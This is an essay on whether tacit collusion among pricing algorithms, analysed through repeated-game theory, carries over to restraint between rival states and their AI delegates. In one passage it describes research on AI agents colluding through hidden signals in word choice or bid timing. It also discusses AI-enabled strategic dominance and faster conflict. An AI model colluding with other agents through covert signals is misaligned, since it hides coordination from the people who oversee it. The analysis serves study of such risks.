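# Does tacit collusion among pricing algorithms carry over to security rivalry between states?

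## Tacit collusion, the security dilemma and the claimed likeness

Tacit collusion occurs when rival firms keep prices above the competitive level by responding to each other's moves, without communicating or agreeing. Economists use the idea to explain high prices in markets with few sellers. It has drawn new attention because sellers increasingly leave pricing to software, and because of an experiment with a simple learning program. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* recounts how two copies of the program, competing in a simulated market, learned to keep prices high under the threat of a price war. Such results lead some people to hope that AI systems acting for rival states could likewise learn to avoid arms races and attacks without communicating. That inference depends on how closely the two kinds of rivalry resemble each other.

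### Two petrol stations

Two petrol stations face each other across a road, and each can read the other's price sign. Both charge a high price and earn 100 an hour. One station cuts its price slightly, takes nearly all of its neighbour's trade and earns close to 200. Within the hour the neighbour sees the new price and cuts too, and both end up at a competitive price that earns them 20 an hour each. The station that cut first has gained about 100 once and now forgoes 80 every hour, so by the second hour of low prices it is worse off than if it had kept its price high. If the neighbour had taken a month to notice, the cut would have been very profitable.

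The price cut is a deviation, a move that breaks the restraint for a short-term gain. The neighbour's answer is retaliation, a costly response that makes deviating unprofitable. The reaction lag is the time between the two, including the time it takes to detect the deviation. Monitoring is what each side can observe of the other's moves, and with how much error. The calculation also assumes that the owner cares about the later hours. Economists represent this with a discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's.

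Residents of Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, sued the owners of four of its nine petrol stations for fixing prices. Their expert calculated that over five years the four had charged on average 56 cents a gallon more than stations on nearby Cape Cod, of which transport costs explained only 21 cents. In *White v. R.M. Packer Co*, Lynch (2011), writing for a US federal appeals court, explained how such prices could last without any conspiracy. A local commission had refused every application for a new station since 1997, and drivers could not go elsewhere for fuel. Because prices were posted, stations could respond to each other in real time, so a station that undercut its rivals would gain very little before they matched it. Raising the price also carried little risk, because a station whose rivals did not follow could lower its price again before it lost many customers.

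The residents lost because they could not show an agreement to fix prices, which is what American law forbids. If the owners had met and settled on the same prices, that would have been explicit collusion, which works through communication and is illegal. European law makes a similar distinction, although de Bijl, in *Misconceptions about tacit collusion*, points out that buyers suffer much the same harm either way. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion only on the assumption that people find it difficult and unstable, which may not hold for AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classes it as steganographic collusion when agents pass each other hidden signals, for instance through their choice of words or the timing of a bid. Because those agents communicate, their collusion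 is not tacit in the sense used here.

Harrington (2011), in *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, modelled firms that collude without communicating. They all understand that rivals will match a price increase, but they do not know who should lead or how much to raise prices. Their prices settled above the competitive level but below the best prices they could have sustained by talking.

### How much collusion

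Researchers therefore need a scale, and two prices fix its ends. The Nash price is the price at which no firm gains by changing its own price alone. For two sellers with identical goods and equal costs it is simply the cost of the good. Where some drivers prefer the station on their own side of the road, it lies somewhat higher. The monopoly price is the one that maximizes the firms' joint profit, which is what a single owner of both stations would charge. The collusion index states how far the observed outcome lies between them:

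collusion index = (observed price − Nash price) ÷ (monopoly price − Nash price)

With a Nash price of 1.50, a monopoly price of 2.00 and an observed price of 1.80, the index is 0.6. Researchers also compute the index from profits. If demand falls linearly as the price rises and unit costs are constant, a price index of 0.6 corresponds to a profit index of 0.84, because price increases near the monopoly price add hardly any profit. An index of 0.8 can therefore describe quite different prices, depending on which version a study reports.

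### The security dilemma

A security dilemma is a situation in which what one state does to make itself safer makes its rival less safe, so that both may arm or attack out of fear. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that this rarely happens in private life, where a householder who puts bars on the windows threatens only burglars. He illustrated the dilemma with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that Germany meant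 its navy for use against Britain, but he noted that the British fleet also put German colonies and trade at risk, whatever Britain intended.

The security counterpart of tacit collusion is mutual restraint, in which each rival holds back from arming, attacking or racing because the other holds back too. The most serious deviation is a first strike, an attack meant to disable the rival before it can act.

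### Two games

Game theorists often describe such rivalries with one of two small games. In both, each side chooses to hold back or to arm without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are for one side, and higher is better.

| Own move | Rival's move | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Hold back | 5 (temptation, T) | 2 |
| Hold back | Hold back | 3 (mutual restraint, R) | 3 |
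| Arm | Arm | 1 (mutual conflict, P) | 1 |
| Hold back | Arm | 0 (sucker's payoff) | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival arms. Both sides therefore arm and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. The petrol stations face the same problem, with a price cut in place of arming. The players cannot escape this outcome if they meet only once, but if they meet repeatedly with no known end, the prospect of retaliation can make holding back worthwhile.

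The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's hunters, who can trap a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. In this game, a side that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too, because mutual restraint is worth 3 to it and arming alone is worth 2. It arms only if it fears that the rival will. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for a side that thinks its rival is more likely than not to hold back.

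The comparison with pricing depends on which of the two games fits a given rivalry. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint depends on the threat of retaliation, as it does at the petrol stations. In a stag hunt, it depends mainly on each side's confidence that the other will also hold back, so experiments on price wars are less informative. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a non-profit, notes in a research agenda on cooperation and conflict that the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma is among the most prominent applications of these games. However, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous that it is better modelled as a stag hunt.

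Both games leave out a great deal, including the private information that real states hold about their own strength and the years they spend negotiating and watching each other. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both are usually inadequate models of international conflict. The numbers in the table are best read as a convention that makes experiments comparable, not as estimates of how much anyone values peace.

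### The transfer claim and its opposite

An AI delegate is an AI system that chooses moves for one state or firm, its principal, and pursues that principal's goals. A program that sets a petrol station's prices is the station's delegate. Military examples are less clear-cut. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle, but a commander who is free to ignore the recommendation has not yet delegated the choice.

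The hopeful inference, which can be called the transfer claim, has four premises:

1. Rival sellers can keep prices high because each can see a price cut and answer it at a cost to the seller that made it. Nothing in this mechanism is peculiar to petrol, or to prices.
2. Learning algorithms can arrive at such restraint on their own, without communicating and without instructions to cooperate.
3. Rival states, like rival sellers, face each other repeatedly, and each does better under mutual restraint than under mutual conflict.
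4. AI delegates acting for states will learn or reason at least as well as pricing algorithms do.

It follows, on this view, that the AI delegates of rival states will tend to settle into mutual restraint.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a similar idea from Baum and colleagues, who propose that credible threats of retaliation for attacks on essential AI infrastructure could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. But they base this on nuclear deterrence, in which states usually announce their threats. The transfer claim is bolder because it is that restraint will emerge without states saying anything.

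The pricing side of the comparison is itself open to doubt. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, caution that theory identifies which collusive outcomes can last but is little help in predicting whether a particular industry will reach one. High prices do not prove that it has, either. Quanta Magazine describes newer work in which a seller that ignores its rival's moves, and so cannot threaten anyone, still ends up with high prices against a well-behaved learning algorithm. If pricing programs reach high prices this way, they have not learned to retaliate, so there is no habit of retaliation to carry over to states.

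The opposing view is that the market results are right but security rivalry lacks the structure that tacit collusion needs. A price cut takes an hour's trade from a competitor, who is still there to respond. A secret arms build-up may go unanswered for years, and a successful first strike may never be answered. Jervis stressed this difference. States that can survive being cheated, or that a surprise attack cannot destroy, can wait to see what the other side does, whereas a hunter who will starve without food today chases the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. The stag hunt example supports his point. If the payoff for holding back against an armed rival falls from 0 to −10, a side must be about 92% sure of the other's restraint before it holds back, up from a little over 50%.

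This view does not assume that AI systems are warlike, since a system that faithfully serves its principal also takes on its principal's quarrels. Hammond and colleagues stress in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning AI agents with different actors does not prevent conflict when the actors' interests diverge. They write that delegation is "far from guaranteed to lead to more cooperative outcomes" and could make conflict faster and larger.

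### One mechanism, two verdicts

Collusion between sellers harms their customers, but restraint between states may benefit outsiders who would otherwise be harmed by a war or a reckless race. Two powers could also restrain each other while dividing up weaker neighbours, however. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, define collusion as cooperative behaviour that is undesired. By that definition, collusion and restraint may work by the same mechanism and differ only in how someone judges the outcome.

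If the transfer claim is right, reversing the methods used to break tacit collusion would promote peace between states. The European Commission made container shipping lines stop publishing their future price intentions, so that each would know less about the others. The US government has bought vaccines in bulk, which makes contracts fewer and larger and gives bidders more to gain from undercutting on each one. Someone who wanted restraint between states would do the opposite, by letting rivals see more of each other's plans and dividing the contest into many small steps.

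### The conditions to check

The dispute depends on particular features of the market case, each of which may be present in some security rivalries but not others.

| Condition | Two petrol stations | Question for rival states, or for firms in a technology race |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Each can change its price every day | Does the contest consist of many moves, or of one that decides it? |
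| Visible moves | Prices stand on a roadside sign | Can each side detect a build-up and tell it from harmless activity? |
| Quick retaliation | The neighbour answers within the hour | How long is the reaction lag? |
| A rival that survives a deviation | The undercut station opens again tomorrow | Can the victim still retaliate? |
| Few players | Two stations, with no room for a third | How many actors could break the restraint? |
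| No known end | Neither expects a last day of trading | Does either side foresee a final round, or a lead that ends the contest? |

Most of these come from the economics of collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues find that collusion is easier to sustain among few firms that interact often, adjust prices quickly and can observe one another, and impossible among firms that do not expect to meet again. They do not list survival as a separate factor, presumably because a price cut so rarely destroys a competitor overnight. For a petrol station, the retaliation survival probability, the chance that the victim of a deviation can still retaliate, is close to 1. They come closest to the problem when they discuss innovation. A drastic invention can give one firm such an advantage that its rivals lose much of their power to hurt it, and the prospect of such an invention makes collusion harder to sustain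 even among ordinary firms.

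## What repeated-game theory says restraint requires

Repeated-game theory studies rivals who face the same choice repeatedly and can base each move on earlier ones. It turns the petrol stations' sums into conditions that anyone can check with numbers. The standard results assume that the victim of a deviation can still retaliate, and that assumption fails if the deviation disables the victim.

### How patient the rivals must be

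In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are T = 5 for arming alone, R = 3 for mutual restraint and P = 1 for mutual conflict. Under a rule game theorists call grim trigger, both sides hold back until one of them arms, after which both arm for ever. With a discount factor of δ, a payoff t periods away has a weight of δᵗ.

If both keep to the rule, each gets R in every period, which is worth

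R + δR + δ²R + … = R ÷ (1 − δ)

A side that deviates gets T once and P in every later period, which is worth

T + δP ÷ (1 − δ)

Holding back pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns this into R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. A deviator gains 2 at once and then forgoes 2 in every later period. At δ = 0.5, those later losses are worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2, the same as the immediate gain.

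Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, outlined this kind of punishment for firms, which return permanently to ordinary competition once they suspect cheating. The threat is credible because once one side arms in every period, the other does better by arming too. Fudenberg and Maskin describe Friedman as an early exception in a literature that mostly studied players who do not discount the future.

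Retaliation need not last for ever. If both sides return to restraint after three periods of conflict, the threshold rises only to 0.54, and if they return after two, it rises to 0.62. With these payoffs, a single period of conflict is not enough, because the deviator gains 2 now and loses 2 later, and the later loss is discounted.

The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If arming alone is worth 20 instead of 5, it rises to 0.89. If mutual conflict is worth −10 instead of 1, it falls to 0.13, so the prospect of a terrible war makes restraint easier to sustain, as long as each side believes the other would fight it.

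Passing the threshold makes restraint possible but does not make it likely. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter, shows that if both players defect whatever has happened before, neither gains by changing course. Two very patient states can therefore arm against each other indefinitely, each responding sensibly to the other. The transfer claim must also explain why AI delegates would reach the cooperative equilibrium, which the discount factor does not explain.

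### Speed as a number

A deviator enjoys its advantage for the length of the reaction lag, so that is the relevant period. With a discount rate of r a year and a reaction lag of L years,

δ = exp(−rL)

At r = 10%, a payoff one year away is worth about 0.905 of the same payoff today. Setting δ to 0.5 gives L = ln 2 ÷ 0.1, or about 6.9 years. The threat of permanent conflict can sustain restraint if detection and response together take less than that. With a longer delay, no threat can, because mutual conflict is the worst that one side can impose on the other in this game.

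The table shows how large the temptation to defect can be, at different lags, before restraint fails. A side receives each payoff at a yearly rate for as long as the situation lasts.

| Reaction lag | δ at 10% a year | Highest T at which restraint holds (R = 3, P = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.9997 | about 7,300 |
| 1 month | 0.992 | about 242 |
| 1 year | 0.905 | 22 |
| 5 years | 0.607 | 6.1 |
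| 6.9 years | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10 years | 0.368 | 4.2 |

By this calculation, AI delegates that detect and respond to each other's moves within a day could sustain restraint against almost any temptation. This is the best case for the claim that tacit collusion carries over to security rivalry, but it depends on some generous assumptions.

The permissible lag depends partly on the discount rate, which rises if a side thinks the contest may soon end. If a government has an ordinary discount rate of 10% a year and also sees a 20% yearly risk that the contest will end, its effective rate is about 30%. This shortens the permissible lag from 6.9 years to 2.3.

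The table also assumes that the deviator's gain builds up gradually, like a petrol station's extra sales, but some gains arrive all at once. Suppose a side can seize a prize by deviating, then loses 2 a year for ever in the conflict that follows. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that loss is worth 20 today, so even an instant response cannot deter a side from seizing a prize worth more than 20. A lag of 6.9 years lowers the limit to 10. Cutting the lag from seven years to one day therefore only doubles the largest sudden gain that can be deterred, whereas it multiplies the largest gradual gain in the table more than a thousandfold.

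Government contracts illustrate the difference between detecting a price cut and detecting it in time to respond. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, considered sealed bids that officials later open in public to be the ideal instrument for detecting price cuts, since every rival then learns who bid what. Yet antitrust practitioners often recommend sealed bids to break up collusion. As Idowu and colleagues explain, a cartel member can underbid in secret and win the contract before the others can respond.

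### More rivals, and a known end

Suppose n identical firms sell the same good and share the monopoly profit equally. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole profit once, after which retaliation drives the price down to cost and leaves everyone with nothing. In the formula, T is the whole profit, R is one nth of it and P is zero, so the threshold becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The minimum discount factor that sustains collusion is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. At a discount rate of 10%, the longest permissible lag before rivals respond to a price cut falls from 6.9 years with two firms to about 4.1 years with three and just over one year with ten. Each extra firm reduces the others' share of the collusive profit and increases what each could gain by undercutting.

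Stigler was more concerned with detection. In his model a seller cannot see its rivals' prices and has to infer secret price cuts from the customers it loses, but some customers leave anyway. A cheat can therefore take a few customers from each rival without arousing suspicion. With ten sellers and 100 buyers, of whom 90% normally stay with their supplier, Stigler calculated that a cheat could raise its sales without arousing suspicion by 5.4% if it took customers from one rival, and by about 50% if it took them from all nine. If the nine pooled their records, the cheat could gain only 28.9%. Pooling has a weakness, however, because the cheat may be one of the firms supplying the records.

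Stigler observed that colluders who detect cheating slowly can still set prices slightly above the competitive level, so that cheating brings little profit. States with poor intelligence about each other could likewise settle for modest restraint that neither is much tempted to abandon.

Stigler's data suggest that the number of competitors matters less than the formula implies. Across four Midwestern states in 1961, a county with twice as many radio stations had advertising rates only about 5% lower, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. A single newcomer can still disrupt a collusive arrangement. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile market, where three operators had all avoided launching low-cost brands until a fourth company entered in 2012 and forced them to launch some.

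A known final round undermines restraint more than an extra rival does. Suppose both sides know that the tenth round is the last. In that round they have no future to protect, so both arm. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, where restraint would earn them nothing later, so they arm then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both sides arm from the start. This argument, called backward induction, applies to a prisoner's dilemma of any known, fixed length. If the players know only that each round may be the last, they have no known final round to reason back from, and the risk of an ending adds to the discount rate.

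Restraint in a stag hunt does not unravel in this way, because a side that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to arm, even in the last round. Whether a foreseeable end rules out restraint therefore depends on which game the two sides are playing.

### Price wars that nobody provoked

Real rivals often see only noisy signs of each other's actions. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares them to someone playing dice against a possible cheat. A player who would lose 15 rounds in 50 by chance, but loses 20, may just be unlucky. If he keeps losing at that rate and has lost 400 rounds after 1,000, he can be fairly sure that the die is loaded, but by then he has lost a good deal of money.

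Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model colluding firms that cannot observe each other's output. The firms see only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces or when demand is weak. They restrict output until the price drops below a trigger level, then compete normally for a fixed number of periods before resuming collusion. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a return to competition more likely, and the scheme works if the expected loss from that competition offsets the immediate gain.

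No firm in this model ever cheats. When the price collapses, every firm knows that weak demand caused it, but they start a price war anyway. If they didn't, low prices would have no consequences and each firm would start to overproduce. Green and Porter give an example in which the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the level that triggers a price war, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then have about one price war a year, which takes up a fifth of their time. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

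In Green and Porter's model, recurrent price wars help sustain collusion, though economists had usually taken them as a sign that it was failing. By the same logic, occasional crises between two states would not prove that their restraint had broken down. But a ten-week price war costs railways some profit, whereas the security equivalent would be an arms build-up or a clash that neither side had provoked.

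The scheme also requires every firm to use the same trigger price and the same length of price war. Green and Porter thought firms could in principle arrive at these tacitly, but found it more natural to assume an explicit agreement. Later evidence from software weakens that assumption. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues placed simple trial-and-error learning programs in a simulated market adapted from Green and Porter's. Given enough time, the programs learned to collude without communicating. They responded to low prices with price wars that were harsh at first and then faded, whether a deviation or weak demand had caused the low prices.

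A small extension of the earlier formula shows how much noise restraint can bear. Let f be the probability of a false alarm in a period when both sides hold back, and d the probability of an alarm when one of them arms. If any alarm starts permanent conflict, the comparison between holding back and deviating becomes, for payoffs of 5, 3 and 1,

δ ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + d − 2f)

With perfect monitoring (d = 1 and f = 0) the threshold is 0.5, as before. With d = 0.6 and f = 0.1 it rises to 0.71. If an alarm is less than twice as likely after a deviation as after good behaviour, the threshold exceeds 1 and no amount of patience will sustain restraint. False alarms also reduce the benefits of restraint. With f = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the two sides average about 2.05 per period instead of 3, because a false alarm eventually leads them to war.

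### How faster moves can destroy cooperation

If each side sees the other's moves perfectly, a lower interest rate, more frequent moves and faster news all have the same effect on cooperation. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, analyzed these changes separately when information is noisy, and were the first to show that more frequent moves can then make cooperation harder.

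Suppose two states judge each other's conduct by a single noisy indicator, and a full year of secret arming shifts its yearly average by three standard deviations. If each state can change its forces only once a year, an alarm set halfway between the averages with and without secret arming catches 93% of deviations and goes off wrongly in 7% of years. Restraint then requires a yearly δ of at least 0.56, and it holds because the actual δ is 0.905.

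If both states can change their forces every day, each can retaliate sooner, but no alarm setting sustains restraint. Daily readings are much noisier than yearly averages, so one day of arming shifts the indicator by only 0.16 standard deviations. An alarm set halfway between the indicator's average with arming and its average without goes off on 53% of the days when one side arms and on 47% of the days when neither does. Restraint needs the first figure to be twice the second. A stricter alarm reaches that ratio only if it goes off by chance about once in 300 years. A day of arming then raises the probability of retaliation by less than one in 100,000, and the expected loss is about a thirtieth of the gain.

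Firms that move daily cannot sustain collusion by judging each other on a whole year's readings, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007) explain in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*. A firm that sees good figures early in the review period can overproduce for the rest of it with little risk. If the early figures are bad, both firms will cut output to avoid a price war, so a firm that overproduces at the start keeps the whole gain and bears only part of the cost of the later cuts. Each firm therefore overproduces from the beginning.

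They proved that two firms selling identical goods cannot collude at all, in the limit of ever more frequent moves, if three conditions hold:

- noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events
- firms can respond to it quickly
- the information reflects total output only, so that nobody can tell which firm has deviated

In their numerical example, with an interest rate of 10%, firms that adjust output 100 times a year can earn at most 1.5% more than the competitive profit, while the monopoly outcome would earn them 12.5% more. The collusion index, measured by profit, is therefore at most about 0.12. Collusion is also hard to sustain when firms move very rarely, because each deviation then lasts a long time, so an intermediate interval is best for collusion.

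The producers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, ran into the same trouble when they first tried to collude by watching a target price. The price stayed low, and when the European firms correctly accused the American company ADM of overproducing, its representative replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". The cartel solved the problem by having its trade association collect each company's output figures every month, and any company that had sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The members then had separate figures for each company and received them only once a month, so the conditions that make collusion impossible no longer held.

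Sannikov and Skrzypacz extend their result beyond cartels to partners who share the proceeds of hidden effort. It does not apply directly to two states, because they usually monitor each other separately and know whom to suspect. When suspicion falls on one state, that state can make a concession instead of both going to war, which preserves much of the value of restraint. Arranging such concessions without communicating would be difficult. Sannikov and Skrzypacz also caution that separate monitoring helps very little if the signals about the two sides are highly correlated.

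Cooperation also depends on the kind of news the players receive. In the model of Pearce and colleagues, information comes as sudden events. If the events point to cheating, as the discovery of a new missile silo would, some cooperation survives however often the players move. If they point to good behaviour, as a clean inspection would, frequent moves make cooperation impossible, because the absence of good news over a short interval is almost no evidence of cheating.

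Speed therefore helps sustain restraint only if monitoring keeps up with it. An AI delegate that can respond to a clearly visible deviation within a day gets the full benefit of the shorter lag. But if two delegates can change their forces every minute while evidence about their actions accumulates as slowly as before, they have many more opportunities to cheat and less evidence about what the other did at each one.

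### What a readable program can add

All these results depend on the players meeting again. Software may offer another route to restraint, because a program can be a commitment that the rival can read in advance.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a computer program that receives the other's program as input and then makes the move. One such program holds back if the text of the rival's program is identical to its own and arms otherwise. If both sides submit it, both hold back and get 3. A side that switches to any other program faces an armed rival and gets at most 1, so neither side can gain by switching. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium of a single encounter, without later retaliation or any condition on the discount factor.

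This requires each side to read the exact program that will make the move, and neither side may replace it afterwards. Comparing texts is also fragile, since a stray space would set off a conflict between two otherwise identical programs. As in the theory of repeated games, restraint is only one possible equilibrium, and a pair of programs that always arm is another. To hold back, the two sides must arrive at the same text independently, which is hard to imagine without the kind of communication that tacit restraint is supposed to make unnecessary. And if a delegate is built on a large neural network, the other side can have its code and still be far from knowing what it will do.

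Salcedo (2015), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, concludes that under certain conditions collusion between firms is inevitable, whereas the other theories show only that it is possible. In his model, each firm commits to a pricing algorithm for a while, its rival may decode the algorithm, and either firm occasionally gets the chance to revise its own. When the conditions hold, every equilibrium brings the two firms close to the monopoly profit.

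The argument depends on a program staying fixed for some time after a rival has decoded it. Suppose one petrol station runs a program that would match a higher price, and its neighbour has decoded that program. The neighbour can safely adopt a program that raises the price, because it knows the first station's program will follow and cannot change in the meantime. Low prices therefore cannot last, because some station can always profit by leading them up.

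The conclusion holds only if algorithms respond to the market much faster than their owners can revise them, and if decoding a rival's algorithm reveals how it actually behaves. An online retailer's prices are public, and a competitor can probe them every day. A state has strong reasons to conceal the rules its military systems follow, because an enemy who knew them could look for ways around them. The state can also install new software overnight, after a rival has decoded the old version.

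## How security rivalry changes those conditions

The standard threshold for restraint assumes that the victim of a deviation can still retaliate. A state hit by a successful first strike may be unable to, and accounting for this changes the result substantially.

### When the victim may be unable to answer

Let σ stand for the retaliation survival probability. If the victim can retaliate, both sides get P in every later period, as in the standard case. If it cannot, the attacker gets W in every later period. Holding back pays if

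R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[σP + (1 − σ)W]

Take the earlier payoffs, T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, and set W at 5, so that an attacker who disables its rival goes on enjoying the payoff for arming alone. The condition then simplifies to

δ × σ ≥ 0.5

Greater patience or a faster response raises δ, which can make up for a lower chance of survival, but only up to a point, because δ is always less than 1.

| σ | Lowest δ that sustains restraint | Longest reaction lag at 10% a year |
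|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.9 years |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 5.9 years |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 4.1 years |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 1.8 years |
| 0.51 | 0.98 | about 10 weeks |
| 0.5 or less | none | none |

Once σ falls to 0.5, restraint fails no matter how patient the two sides are or how fast the victim would have responded. A reaction lag of one day could hold back almost any gradual temptation when survival was certain, but it makes no difference here.

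The cut-off depends on how much the attacker stands to win and how much retaliation would hurt. For a very patient player it is

σ ≥ (W − R) ÷ (W − P)

Nuclear retaliation makes P far worse. If P is −100, the cut-off drops to 2 ÷ 105, or about 2%, so an attacker would have to be about 98% sure of escaping retaliation for a strike to be worthwhile. This is why nuclear powers can restrain each other even if neither is certain that its forces would survive. A very large prize weakens the effect. If victory brought lasting dominance worth 100 per period, the same nuclear threat would deter an attack only if σ were at least about 0.49.

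The nuclear figure also assumes that the victim would carry out its threat. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma it would, because it gets 1 by fighting back and 0 by submitting. If it gets −100 by fighting back, it does better to submit. Jervis noted that when mutual conflict becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game turns into Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not back down. To deter the other side, a state that would carry out its threat only one time in ten needs a 19% chance of being able to retaliate, not 2%.

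Jervis regarded the harm a state would suffer if exploited as the strongest force behind the security dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent because the sea gave it time to stop an aggressor who had shown his intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor's intentions were clear, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. A state can even benefit when its rival is better protected. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack. The United States would lose some power to coerce the Soviet Union, but the Soviet government would have less reason to fire its missiles first if it was confident they would survive.

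### What machine speed does to survival

Faster machines raise σ if they speed up the response and lower it if they speed up the attack. Suppose an attack takes 30 minutes on average to disable the victim's forces, the victim takes 10 minutes on average to respond, and both times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution. The probability that the victim responds before its forces are disabled is then σ = 30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.75. If machines make both the attack and the response ten times faster, σ stays at 0.75, because it depends only on their relative speed. If only the response becomes ten times faster, σ rises to 0.97, and if only the attack does, it falls to 0.23. Petrol stations don't face this problem, because a faster price cut by one leaves its neighbour just as able to respond.

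A state that doubts its forces would survive an attack can let software retaliate at the first warning. This raises σ, but also the risk of accidental war. With restraint worth 3 a year, nuclear conflict worth −100 a year and a discount rate of 10%, one false alarm every 333 years on average reduces the value of restraint to zero, which is no better than staying permanently disarmed beside an armed rival.

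Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI could also help an attacker by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making possible a missile defence that stops whatever the victim has left. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are more doubtful. They point out that a state would gain decisive dominance only if it could bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. The 2% cut-off supports them. Even after the extraordinary technical feat of reducing the chance of nuclear retaliation from near certainty to 10%, an attacker would do better to hold back unless the prize was enormous.

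### Shifts of power that last

A price war leaves both stations roughly as strong as before. In a security rivalry, one side may see the other grow permanently stronger, and this shift can cause war even if neither side has deviated yet.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when war destroys value they could have divided between them. Two of his answers are that states have reasons to misrepresent their strength, and that they cannot bind themselves to honour a bargain later, when they may be strong enough to break it. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other.

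In a simple example, two states dispute a territory that yields a payoff of 1 a year, and whoever wins a war keeps it forever. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, permanent possession is worth 10. War reduces each side's payoff by 1. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance from next year on.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 7 − 1 = 6. If it waits, it can get at most the territory's whole yield this year, worth 1. From next year the rising state could get 6 by fighting, so it will never concede more than the remaining 4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, which is less than 6, so the declining state attacks. The rising state would willingly promise to stay generous, because it would lose heavily in a war today, but nobody could enforce the promise.

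Patience helps sustain collusion, but here it gives the declining state more reason to fight, because a patient state cares more about its later weakness. If δ were 0.5, the whole territory would be worth only 2, a war now would bring the declining state 0.4, and it would accept the first year's yield instead. If power shifted more slowly, with the declining state's chance of winning falling by one percentage point a year, the two sides could always find a peaceful division that both preferred to war.

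Patell and Guest apply this to a United States that might acquire powerful AI well before anyone else. Its adversaries may fear for their survival and act before that happens, even if such dominance is technically impossible, because they act on what they believe. American promises have two problems. A penalty for breaking a promise that looks heavy today may look trivial compared with what a dominant state could gain. The people who made the promise may also leave office, or change their minds as dominance comes within reach. An AI delegate would have the second problem too, because its principal can give it new goals.

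They do think reassurance is possible. An adversary may doubt that decisive dominance is possible, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone. If the adversary gave each of these an even chance, assuming the ones before it held, it would put the chance of all three at one in eight. Reassurance only has to lower that estimate below the level at which a preventive war looks worthwhile, and it only has to last until the adversary catches up.

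### Gains measured against the rival's

The threshold also assumes that each side cares only about its own payoff. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, objected that states also worry about relative gains, because a partner that gains more than they do may later use its advantage against them.

Suppose each side subtracts from its own payoff a fraction k of what its rival gets. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is then worth 3 − 3k, arming alone is still worth 5 because the rival gets nothing, and mutual conflict is worth 1 − k. The threshold becomes

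δ ≥ (2 + 3k) ÷ (4 + k)

In the prisoner's dilemma, the minimum discount factor that sustains restraint is 0.65 at k = 0.25 and 0.78 at k = 0.5. At k = 1 it reaches 1, and restraint is impossible because each side counts the other's gain as an equal loss. In the stag hunt, restraint fails at a lower k. Arming alone is worth 2 and mutual restraint is worth 3 − 3k, so once k exceeds one third, each side would rather arm even if it is sure the other will hold back.

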